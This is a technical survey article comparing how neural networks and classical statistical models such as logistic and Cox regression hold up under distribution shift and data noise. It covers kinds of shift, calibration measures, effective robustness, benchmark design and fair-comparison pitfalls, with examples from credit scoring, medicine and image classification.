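# Robustness to distribution shift and noise: neural networks compared with classical statistical models

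## The models compared and the ways data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data it is later used on. Noise is error in the data, such as a mistyped income or a wrong diagnosis. Both can make predictions worse, and researchers in statistics and machine learning have long asked whether neural networks or classical statistical models are more robust to them. Neural networks compute predictions through layers of simple units with adjustable weights. Classical models, such as linear and logistic regression, have few parameters and a form that the analyst fixes in advance.

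The question of which models are more robust has no single answer, partly because "robust" has several meanings. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning* (2024), a paper about official statistics, describes three that overlap only a little. Some machine-learning researchers mean resistance to attack, as when someone alters a few pixels to change how a system classifies an image. Others mean steady performance when the data change between training and use. Traditional statisticians are more likely to think of robust statistics, which aims to keep a few outliers or a slightly wrong assumption from greatly changing an estimate. A regression that is robust in this last sense, because a mistyped income barely affects its estimates, can still predict poorly when a recession changes the data.

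The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote argue in *Beyond generalization* (2023) that "robust" has a definite meaning only when we specify what should stay stable, how much it may vary, what is changing, and how far that may change. For example, "this credit model is robust" could become "this model's ranking of applicants worsens by less than a stated amount under the changes in applicants we expect over three years".

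"More robust" can still mean either scoring higher after a shift or losing less of the original score. If a network's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and a regression's falls from 75% to 72%, the network is more robust in the first sense and the regression in the second. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) uses the second sense, defining robustness by the difference in correctness with and without a disturbance. By that definition alone, a useless model that assigns every applicant the same risk is perfectly robust, because it ranks applicants at chance level both before and after the shift.

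### The model families

The models differ in flexibility, that is, in how many shapes of relation they can represent. Classical statistical models are the most rigid. They include linear and logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, Cox regression for the time until an event, and exponential smoothing for forecasts. Logistic regression sets the logarithm of the odds of an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the inputs:

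log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

With ten inputs, the analyst estimates eleven numbers. If the true relation is curved in a way that no choice of those numbers can reproduce, the model is misspecified.

Robust statistical estimators usually keep the same model form but change how the model is fitted. In ordinary least squares, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so one outlier can pull the whole line towards it. A robust estimator slows or caps that growth. The median is the simplest example. If the largest of five incomes becomes a thousand times larger, the median does not change, even though the mean rises sharply.

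Tree ensembles are more flexible. A decision tree splits cases by thresholds (income below some figure, then debt above another) and gives one prediction for each resulting group. Small changes in the data can change a single tree considerably. A random forest averages many trees grown on resampled data, which makes its predictions more stable. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. These ensembles are neither classical models nor neural networks, so their results are not evidence for either group.

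A neural network trained from scratch learns all its weights, often thousands or millions, from the data for the task. A pretrained network first learns from broad data, such as large collections of text or images, and is then applied or adapted to the task. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks for data in rows and columns. They take a labelled table as input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. A pretrained network has learned from more data than one trained from scratch, and the extra data may cover cases that the task's training set lacks, though the network need not be more flexible in form.

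Flexibility has a price. For a numerical outcome, the expected squared error of a prediction at a given point is a sum of three terms:

expected squared error = irreducible scatter + bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic distance between the model's average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much the prediction would change with a different training sample. Rigid models tend to have more bias and flexible ones more variance. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat concluded from this trade-off that general-purpose networks would stay inadequate for hard problems of perception. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay on the theory of deep learning, recounts how this prediction failed. Together, bias and variance describe error on new cases from the same population, but they give no guarantee about error on a different one.

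The distinction between neural networks and statistical models is also unclear. Gelman, in *Neural nets vs. regression models*, treats networks as a special case of statistical models, estimated in a different way. A commenter under the same post cites the physicist David MacKay as saying that logistic regression is itself a neural network, with inputs, one output and no hidden layer. *The uneasy relationship* argues instead that training a large network is more like teaching a skill than fitting a curve, even though the equations and code look alike. Yet the final step in its main example is a classical model. A network first learns from unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of numbers, and an ordinary linear classifier then uses those numbers to predict the label. The system could be called a network or a linear model with unusually good inputs, and the choice is partly a matter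 of taste.

### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The training cases come from a joint distribution P, and the cases in use come from a distribution Q. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. A model f then has two expected losses:

E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)] on new cases from P, and E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] on cases from Q

Cases from P are in-distribution, even if they weren't used to fit the model. Cases from Q are out-of-distribution when Q differs from P. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives an example from census data in which a model built to predict employment in West Virginia was right for 70% of people there and 61% of people in Maryland.

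Any shift is a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

In each standard kind of shift, one factor of the joint distribution of X and Y changes and the other stays the same. For example, a lender might fit a model to the loans it granted in 2013, with income, debts and credit score as X and default as Y.

**Covariate shift** changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). For example, a lender with a model trained on 2013 applicants might start advertising to younger people with short credit histories. The mix of applicants changes, but an applicant with a given income, debt and score is as likely to default as before. A model that had the right probability for every profile would still be right. But a model may be wrong about profiles that were rare in 2013, because it had few examples to learn from.

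**Label shift** changes P(Y) and leaves P(X|Y) alone. Defaults become more common, while defaulters as a group look just as defaulters did before, and so do those who repay. Bayes' rule gives the consequence for a single applicant with inputs x:

P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

Only the last bracket changes, so every applicant's odds of default change by the same factor. If the default rate rises from 15.6% to 23.3%, that factor is about 1.64. An applicant whose risk was 10% now has a risk of about 15%, and the ranking of applicants by risk stays the same. Adding log 1.64, roughly 0.5, to the intercept b₀ fully corrects a logistic regression for this change.

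**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between the inputs and the outcome. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example. In a recession, a builder may become twice as likely to default at the same income and score while a civil servant's risk stays the same, so no single multiplier can correct the predictions. The shift may not be visible in new applications, because applicants may look the same as before until they stop repaying. The statistician David Hand's argument for simple models rests partly on such changes.

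The categories overlap, since label shift generally changes P(Y|X) too, if only by that one common factor. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) separates them by the direction of cause. It reserves covariate shift for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift (its "prior probability shift") for problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. On that view, pure label shift is a slightly artificial assumption for loans. The paper also requires P(X) to stay fixed under concept shift in problems like lending, whereas Cai and colleagues allow P(Y|X) to change whether or not P(X) does.

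Researchers use the terms for distribution shifts loosely enough to mislead readers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that they contradicted one another on whether P(Y|X) stays the same. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with Covid-19 symptoms that became less typical as the virus mutated, but that is a change in P(X|Y), which label shift holds constant.

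Real shifts tend to be mixtures of different types. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes the criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow an assumption for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that arises when one follows the other. Cai and colleagues split a model's rise in loss into parts. They construct a distribution of inputs that are common in both places, West Virginia and Maryland in their example, and compare the losses under each place's P(Y|X) on those inputs. The difference is the part due to the change in P(Y|X). The rest comes from moving between the shared inputs and each place's own mix. The remedies differ, since reweighting the old data may be enough when familiar but difficult cases have become more frequent, while a changed P(Y|X) may call for new labels or new input variables.

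### Discrimination and calibration

A shift can damage a model's ranking of cases, its predicted probabilities, or both. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that ranks no better than chance and 1 for one that ranks perfectly. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about a fifth of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 20% should default.

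A model can discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of an ovarian cancer model with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged but makes even women at extreme risk appear safe.

The default rates in the label-shift example above come from *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fitted logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble to 134,804 loans made in 2013 through the American lending platform LendingClub, then applied the models to 293,057 loans from 2016. Discrimination was already weak on the 2013 loans and did not deteriorate. The AUC of logistic regression was 0.637 on held-out loans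 from 2013 and 0.653 on loans from 2016. Calibration was poor, with predicted and observed default rates differing by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points across ten equal-sized groups of borrowers. Shifting the intercept so that the average prediction matched the 2016 default rate cut the gap to between 0.5 and 3 points.

This looks like label shift, but the data are not enough to confirm it. The public file omits loans that were still unresolved, so part of the rise in defaults may reflect which of the 2016 loans had already ended. The diagnostics were also rather insensitive. When Shoeibi and colleagues artificially changed the relation by relabelling loans, the diagnostics responded clearly only for random forests at the strongest setting, which altered 9.2% of the labels. They did not test any neural networks.

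### Errors in the data

The effect of noise depends on where it enters the data. Label noise is a wrong recorded outcome, such as a repaid loan that a clerk marks as a default. Fitting then uses the wrong outcome as if it were correct. Outliers are extreme values or foreign cases in the training data, such as an income with three extra zeros or a batch of business loans in a file of personal ones. Statisticians since Peter Huber have modelled outliers as contamination, in which a small fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary other source. Label noise and outliers both affect the fitted model, so they can distort predictions even for applicants whose own records are correct.

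Input noise at prediction time corrupts the model's inputs but does not change the fitted model. For example, an applicant might round up her income, or a camera might work in bad light. Freiesleben and Grote cite a field study in Thailand where a system for detecting diabetic eye disease could not grade many of the images because of the lighting in the clinics, though it had been as good as certified specialists in development. If the training inputs were equally noisy, there is no shift, and the model has already adapted to the noise. New noise is a distribution shift, and usually a mixed one, because the recorded inputs have a different distribution and the same input no longer implies the same outcome. For example, a recorded income of 50,000 no longer implies the same risk.

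### Frozen and refitted models

How much a change in the data matters also depends on whether the model is updated after deployment. A frozen model keeps the parameters it had at release, while a refitted model gets new ones as data arrive. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) similarly distinguishes systems that stay invariant under change from systems that adapt to it. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning* points out that changes in the world or in data collection affect both neural networks and classical models, so both need monitoring and sometimes retraining.

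When a frozen credit model's discrimination falls, the bank has to decide which repair it needs. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes an order for investigating the cause. The analyst first checks whether the fall exceeds sampling error, then whether a new mix of loan products explains it, then whether covariate shift does. Only any remaining fall counts as evidence that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. Wang tests the scheme on simulated data, so its value in a working bank is still unknown. The order is sensible, though, because rebuilding a model is expensive and is the wrong response to a change in the customer mix.

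Refitting the LendingClub models improved ranking only slightly. Shoeibi and colleagues trained new models on 234,445 of the 2016 loans and compared them with the frozen 2013 models on the remaining 58,612. The new models' AUC was higher by 0.008 to 0.016, even though their training set was larger. The intercept correction did far more for calibration, but it used the observed 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known when granting the loans.

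Some models fit neither description neatly. Exponential smoothing revises its estimate of a series' current level with every new observation, even when its smoothing parameter is fixed. A tabular foundation model with frozen weights can still give different predictions once someone adds last month's loans to its input table.

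## How robustness is measured

Common measures of robustness can rank the same two models in opposite orders, as in the earlier comparison of a network and a regression. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on a standard test to 75% on a shifted one, while model B's falls from 90% to 76%. Model B is more accurate on the shifted test, but its shift gap, or fall in accuracy, is 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for model A.

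### Scores, gaps and drops

Among real models, too, the one whose score drops least may not be the one that scores highest. *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning* compared Cox regression with two tree ensembles on patients' health records. In a separate validation cohort, the AUC of the Cox models fell by less than 1% on average and that of the tree ensembles by less than 2%. Yet with the best set of inputs, gradient boosting still ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.826 against 0.788 for Cox regression. A hospital choosing between the two would care mostly about the difference in AUC. The size of the drop matters more to someone judging how far to trust published scores elsewhere.

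The relative drop is the shift gap divided by the in-distribution score, and it can rank models differently from the gap itself. A model that falls from 90% to 80% loses more points than one that falls from 60% to 52% (10 versus 8), but a smaller share of its score (11% versus 13%). In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) call a classifier robust if it is at least 75% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. One network, EfficientNet-L2-NS, was 88% accurate on ImageNet and kept 81% of that accuracy under natural shifts. Another, CLIP-ViT-L-14, was 76% accurate and kept 94%. Multiplying these figures gives both networks an accuracy of roughly 71% on the shifted images, but only CLIP-ViT-L-14 meets the criterion.

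An average score can hide a serious failure in a small group. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, a network that labels online comments as toxic or harmless was right for 92.2% of comments overall. When comments were grouped by the demographic they mention and by whether they were toxic, its accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%. Training that concentrated on the worst group raised this figure to 70.0%. Average and worst-group scores often improve together, as *ConceptScope* (2025) found for 34 image models, but the two scores can rank models differently. Worst-group scores also rest on fewer cases, and in the comment task they varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points against 0.1 for the average.

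With noise, the result also depends on how much of it there is, so researchers plot the score against severity. Two models' curves may cross, with one ahead under mild blur and the other under heavy blur, and then the winner depends on the range tested. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) summarises such a curve by its average relative change:

(1/S) × Σ [a(V_s) / a(V₀) − 1], summed over severity levels s = 1 to S

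Here a(V_s) is the accuracy at level s and a(V₀) the accuracy without disturbance. In that study, severity is the strength of the correlation between a tissue sample's class and its source in the training data, but the same formula works for noise. The paper also accounts for chance-level accuracy. This matters because a fall from 90% to 50% in a balanced two-class task leaves a model no better than chance, yet the relative drop is only 44%. Instead of a curve, statisticians who study contamination often use a limit called the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong.

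### Calibration intercept and slope

To check whether predicted probabilities still hold after a shift, an analyst can fit a small logistic regression to the new data, with the old model's predicted probability p̂ as its only input. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the equation:

logit P(Y=1) = α + β logit(p̂), where logit(p) = log [p / (1 − p)]

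The calibration intercept α should be 0 and the calibration slope β should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. Analysts usually fix β at 1 and estimate α alone to check whether predictions are too high or too low on average. A negative α then means the model overestimates risk.

*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, for example, tested a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 new patients. The AUC was 0.718, compared with 0.708 in the patients used to develop the model. With so few new patients, its confidence interval ran from 0.576 to 0.831, so it is not certain that the ranking held up. The intercept in the new patients was −1.043, which means that the predicted odds were nearly three times too high. A predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk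 of about 26%. Although the risks were badly wrong, the slope was 1.133, fairly close to its ideal value of 1. The name "calibration slope" is therefore easy to misread. Stevens and Poppe, in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

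Taking calibration into account can reverse a ranking of models based on AUC. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment were recommended above a 20% predicted risk, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 would have selected 110.

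Simple recalibration, which helped with the LendingClub loans, also corrected a different Framingham model, for high blood pressure, in *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*. But the base rate may not show which correction a model needs. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a logistic regression for coronary artery disease that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 in Innsbruck. The disease was more common there than in the development data (44% against 31%), which alone would have made the model underestimate risk, but the model overestimated it.

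### Effective robustness

A model that does better in-distribution usually does better out-of-distribution too. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, is the accuracy a model has beyond what this tendency predicts. To calculate it, researchers take five steps:

1. They train many models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution test set.
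2. They plot each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that loses nothing lies on the diagonal.
3. They rescale both axes with the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 98% into 2.
4. They fit a straight line through the models that had no special treatment to make them robust.
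5. For any model, they read the expected out-of-distribution accuracy off the line, convert it back to a percentage and subtract it from the actual accuracy. The difference is the model's effective robustness.

The probit is useful because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line on the original scale would eventually leave the possible range. The rescaling stretches both ends. (Taori and colleagues used the logit, which has a similar shape.)

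Suppose the fitted line is

probit(OOD) = 0.9 × probit(ID) − 0.3

A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy has a probit of 0.842. The line gives 0.9 × 0.842 − 0.3 = 0.457, which converts to an expected accuracy of about 67.6% under shift. For a model at 90%, the probit is 1.282, the line gives 0.853, and the expected accuracy is about 80.3%. If both models score exactly as expected, they lose 12.4 and 9.7 points respectively. The second has the smaller gap and the higher score, but both have zero effective robustness because their accuracy under shift is on the line. Against the same line, model A from the start of this section, which scores 75% under shift, would have an effective robustness of +7.4 points, and model B, which scores 76%, would have −4.3.

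When models' accuracies on shifted data are plotted against their accuracies on the original data, the points can lie close to a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on a newly collected version. A line explained 99.7% of the variance in the rescaled accuracies, and classical models and neural networks fell on the same line. They offer a partial explanation. Suppose two classes form round Gaussian clouds and a linear classifier separates them. The probit of its accuracy is then its margin, the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If a shift moves the centres to 0.7 times their former distance from the boundary and leaves the spread unchanged, it multiplies every such classifier's probit by about 0.7, so the classifiers all lie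 on a line with slope 0.7. The shift may also move the centres in a random direction, but this matters little when there are many input variables. Real images do not form Gaussian clouds, so this is at best a rough explanation of why lines appear.

Accuracy under shift does not always follow a line when plotted against in-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at an unseen hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. A line also fit poorly when ordinary Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.44. Noise with the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images gave a much better fit, with an R² of 0.93, as the Gaussian theory predicts. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) also uses R² to judge whether a line holds for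 tabular data. It plots the macro F1 score as well, which gives each class equal weight, because accuracy can be insensitive when one class is rare.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted data than an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues took networks trained to resist deliberate attacks and tested them on neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. On one of the two video datasets, the networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But attack-resistant versions of one network design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary version. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and they recommend that a method for improving robustness be positive on both measures.

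The choice of in-distribution test set can reverse the result. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared to have greater effective robustness when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the test set was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers the accuracy the line predicts for it and makes its actual accuracy seem high by comparison.

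Shi and colleagues predict out-of-distribution accuracy from both in-distribution scores, by fitting a plane instead of a line. Measured this way, the average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77, and that of models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, fell from 5.96 points to zero. The method requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it does not directly apply to pretrained models whose makers keep their data private.

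### Harder cases or a worse fit

A drop in score may come from harder or noisier cases, from a model that no longer fits, or from both. A model trained on the target data helps to separate them. Let S_Q(f_P) be the score on distribution Q of a model trained on P, and so on. Then the shift gap splits into two parts:

S_P(f_P) − S_Q(f_P) = [S_P(f_P) − S_Q(f_Q)] + [S_Q(f_Q) − S_Q(f_P)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the second is the drop in performance from training on the wrong one. *WILDS* gives the example of a network that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart, so accuracy might be lower there even if the network were trained on local data.

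The two training sets should be the same size, but there is rarely enough labelled target data for that, so *WILDS* often replaces some of the original training data with target data. On the same target photographs, the wheat network trained on this mixture scored 63.3% and the one trained without target data scored 49.6%, so most or all of the 13.7-point difference comes from the training data rather than the difficulty of the photographs. *ControlledShifts* (2026) uses a similar comparison for models that predict the paths of moving objects. It measures stability as the ratio between the error of a model trained without the shift and the error of its counterpart trained with it. Because such comparisons use two models of the same kind, a small difference can also mean that this kind of model fits neither population well.

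In another case, training on the target group did not help. *WILDS* used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Performance was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though they made up more than 90% of the stops. Models trained specifically on the worst-affected groups did no better, probably because the records for those groups were noisier, perhaps as a result of biased policing.

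*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) adds a benchmark that needs no retraining. The model is applied to the new patients, outcomes are simulated as if its predicted risks were exactly right, and the AUC is calculated on those outcomes. The result is the AUC to expect in the new patients if the model is valid. In one simulation, the new patients were more alike and so harder to rank. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 even though the model was still correct, and the benchmark also fell.

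In another simulation, the AUC stayed at 0.92 even though the model was wrong. The new patients varied 1.5 times as much on the single predictor, but its true coefficient had fallen from 3 to 2, and the two changes cancelled out. The gap between the AUC and the benchmark of 0.96 revealed the problem. The calibration slope would also have revealed it, since it would be about 2/3. Comparing the AUC before and after refitting would not, because changing the coefficient on a single predictor leaves the ranking of patients the same.

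The decomposition by Cai and colleagues, mentioned earlier, goes further. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss for inputs x under each population's P(Y|X), and let S now be their distribution of shared inputs. The rise in loss is the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]: familiar but harder cases have become more common
- E_S[R_Q − R_P]: the outcome has changed for the same inputs
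- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]: the model does worse on inputs that were rare or absent in training

There is no sample from S, so Cai and colleagues reweight the cases they have from P and Q. They train a classifier to predict which population a case came from, using only its inputs. When the two samples are the same size, each case gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the other population. Cases that clearly belong to one population therefore get little weight.

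Cai and colleagues tried this on random forests that predict employment. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, the third term accounted for most of the loss in the general population, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The middle term was large for their West Virginia model, which had no data on education. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland by 9 points, to 70%, without training data from Maryland.

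The middle term still mixes two effects, because loss rises both when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes and when outcomes become less predictable. Separating them requires a model trained on the target data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives a more detailed breakdown with confidence intervals, but its method requires the two populations' inputs to overlap and does not yet cover the AUC.

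### Ways of building a test

Synthetic corruption is the easiest test to control. Researchers add noise, blur or simulated fog to existing test cases, as in the image benchmark ImageNet-C. They know what changed and by how much, and the correct labels normally stay the same. But the results may not carry over to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set.

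Researchers build recollected test sets like ImageNetV2 by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as possible. These sets show whether a model stays accurate under small, unplanned differences in the data, but not which differences matter, and the new images may be harder. Miller and colleagues tested whether they were harder using networks trained on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10, so neither the original CIFAR-10 test set nor its recollected version should have favoured them. These networks lost less accuracy on the recollected set than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. The new images are therefore probably somewhat harder for current models, though people do about equally well on both sets.

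Some test sets contain only cases that a particular model got wrong. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of images that the network ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Such a set is useful for finding failures but is a poor basis for comparing model families, because the results depend on the model used to select the images.

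Testing on held-out places or groups comes closer to real use. A researcher trains a model on some hospitals, cameras or customers and tests it on others, as in many of the tests in the tabular benchmarks TableShift and WhyShift. The shift is real, but it is usually a mixture of types, and a result from one unseen hospital may not hold at the next. Results also depend on the choice of datasets. *WILDS* deliberately includes only shifts that caused large drops in performance, so it can't show how common such drops are.

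Testing on a later period simulates how a frozen model will perform after release, provided that nothing from that period influenced its training. However, it covers only the changes that happened to occur, so a model that performed well over a few calm years may still fail in a recession. Time can also interact with other shifts. *WILDS* trained networks on satellite images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. Differences in accuracy between world regions appeared only on the later images, so a test that varied only the region would have missed them.

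## What a fair comparison must hold equal

One model may keep its accuracy better than another because of its type, or because it had more training data, more input variables or an analyst who spent more time on it. To attribute the difference to the type of model, a researcher has to hold the other factors equal, or at least report how they differed.

Whether to hold in-distribution accuracy equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. The model that was more accurate before the shift has an advantage, and someone who only wants the best predictions has no reason to remove it. To find out whether one type of model loses less accuracy than expected, researchers can calculate effective robustness or compare models that happen to have the same in-distribution accuracy.

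### Data, inputs and preprocessing

Large training sets tend to favour flexible models. More data reduces variance, the main weakness of these models, but does little to reduce the bias of a misspecified regression. A neural network may predict less accurately than logistic regression when both are trained on 500 patients, but more accurately with 500,000. A fair comparison should therefore train all models on the same cases and repeat this at several sample sizes.

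Extra inputs usually help the model that gets them while the data stay the same, but they can hurt it after a shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The records include test times as well as results, and the times depend partly on staffing and ward rounds. A network that reads whole records can learn from these times, while a regression on ten test results cannot. If the network gets worse when the hospital changes its routine, the cause is its inputs rather than the type of model. Researchers who compared the network BEHRT with classical risk models also gave the two kinds of model different inputs. Researchers can control for this by running the comparison with identical inputs, and perhaps a second time with everything that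 each model can use.

Preprocessing is harder to equalise, because it is not clear whether it belongs to the data or to the method. Hand (2006) points out in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that linear discriminant analysis may give very different results after an analyst removes skew from the inputs. Decision trees use only the order of an input's values, so taking the logarithm of income hardly affects them. Raw data therefore favour tree ensembles over regressions and networks. A fair comparison gives each model the preprocessing it needs, learned from the training data alone. It also tests all models on the same cases. If the regression drops incomplete records and the trees keep them, the two are tested on different populations.

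### Tuning and the analyst's skill

Analysts get more out of the methods they know best, and Hand expects substantial bias when inventors test their own. He quotes the statistician Hoadley's "ping-pong theorem", which holds that whoever goes second wins. If Hoadley's team showed its data and best result to Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, Breiman could beat it with a random forest, and the team could then beat his result with a set of simple scorecards for different groups of customers.

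Classical models often do worse in comparisons because analysts leave them at their default settings. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, a reply to Hand, describes a regression that predicted bankruptcy as well as elaborate trees did. Its predictions were much worse without interactions, which let the effect of one input depend on another. A logistic regression on the raw inputs can therefore understate how well a classical model can perform.

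Short hyperparameter searches favour boosted trees. *Closing the gap on tabular data with Fourier and Implicit Categorical Features* (2026) plots models' scores against the number of settings tried, averaged over 15 random orders of the trials. XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, reached high scores after few trials and was less sensitive to tuning than the networks.

Giving every model the same tuning time only partly makes a comparison fair. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, sets equal time limits for tuning but warns that the searches are still not equally exhaustive, because some models take longer to fit or fail more often. It therefore reports the number of settings tried for each model.

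Unequal tuning can be acceptable if the researchers disclose it and limit their claims accordingly. *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026) leaves its foundation models untuned, as their makers intend, and gives three boosted-tree programs 25 or 40 tuning trials each. Logistic regression uses default settings, so the paper includes it only for reference and bases no claim on it.

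### Transformers and convolutional networks

A dispute about two kinds of image network shows how much these choices matter. Convolutional networks pass small filters over an image, while transformers use attention to combine information from all its parts. Several studies had concluded that transformers were more robust. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found faults in the comparisons. One study compared transformers pretrained on a large image collection with convolutional networks trained from scratch on a smaller one. Another used only very simple convolutional networks. A third tried to equalise the training procedures by cutting a transformer's training from 300 passes through the data to 100 and removing techniques it relied on. This made the transformer much worse, so that comparison was biased against it.

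Pinto and colleagues compared nine convolutional networks with four transformers. All were pretrained on the same data (ImageNet-21k) and trained further on ImageNet, and each kept its own standard training recipe. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Network | Type | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
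|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | convolutional | 74.0 | 39.9 | 11.0 | 62.7 | 27.3 |
| BiT-R152x4 | convolutional | 78.2 | 47.6 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 35.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 78.0 | 43.2 | 24.2 | 66.3 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 86.3 | 64.6 | 58.2 | 76.8 | 50.1 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | convolutional | 86.6 | 66.0 | 61.1 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Swin-L | transformer | 85.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 48.9 |

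The transformer Swin-L scores 14 to 49 points higher than BiT-R50x1, an older design, on the four shifted sets, but lower than ConvNeXt-XL on all of them. ConvNeXt-XL has 348 million weights to Swin-L's 195 million. ConvNeXt-L, with almost the same number of weights as Swin-L, performs about as well as Swin-L does. BiT-R152x4, a convolutional network, has nearly the same in-distribution accuracy as ViT-B/16 and does better under every shift, but it has more than ten times as many weights. Pinto and colleagues, however, consider the number of weights a poor guide to a network's capacity.

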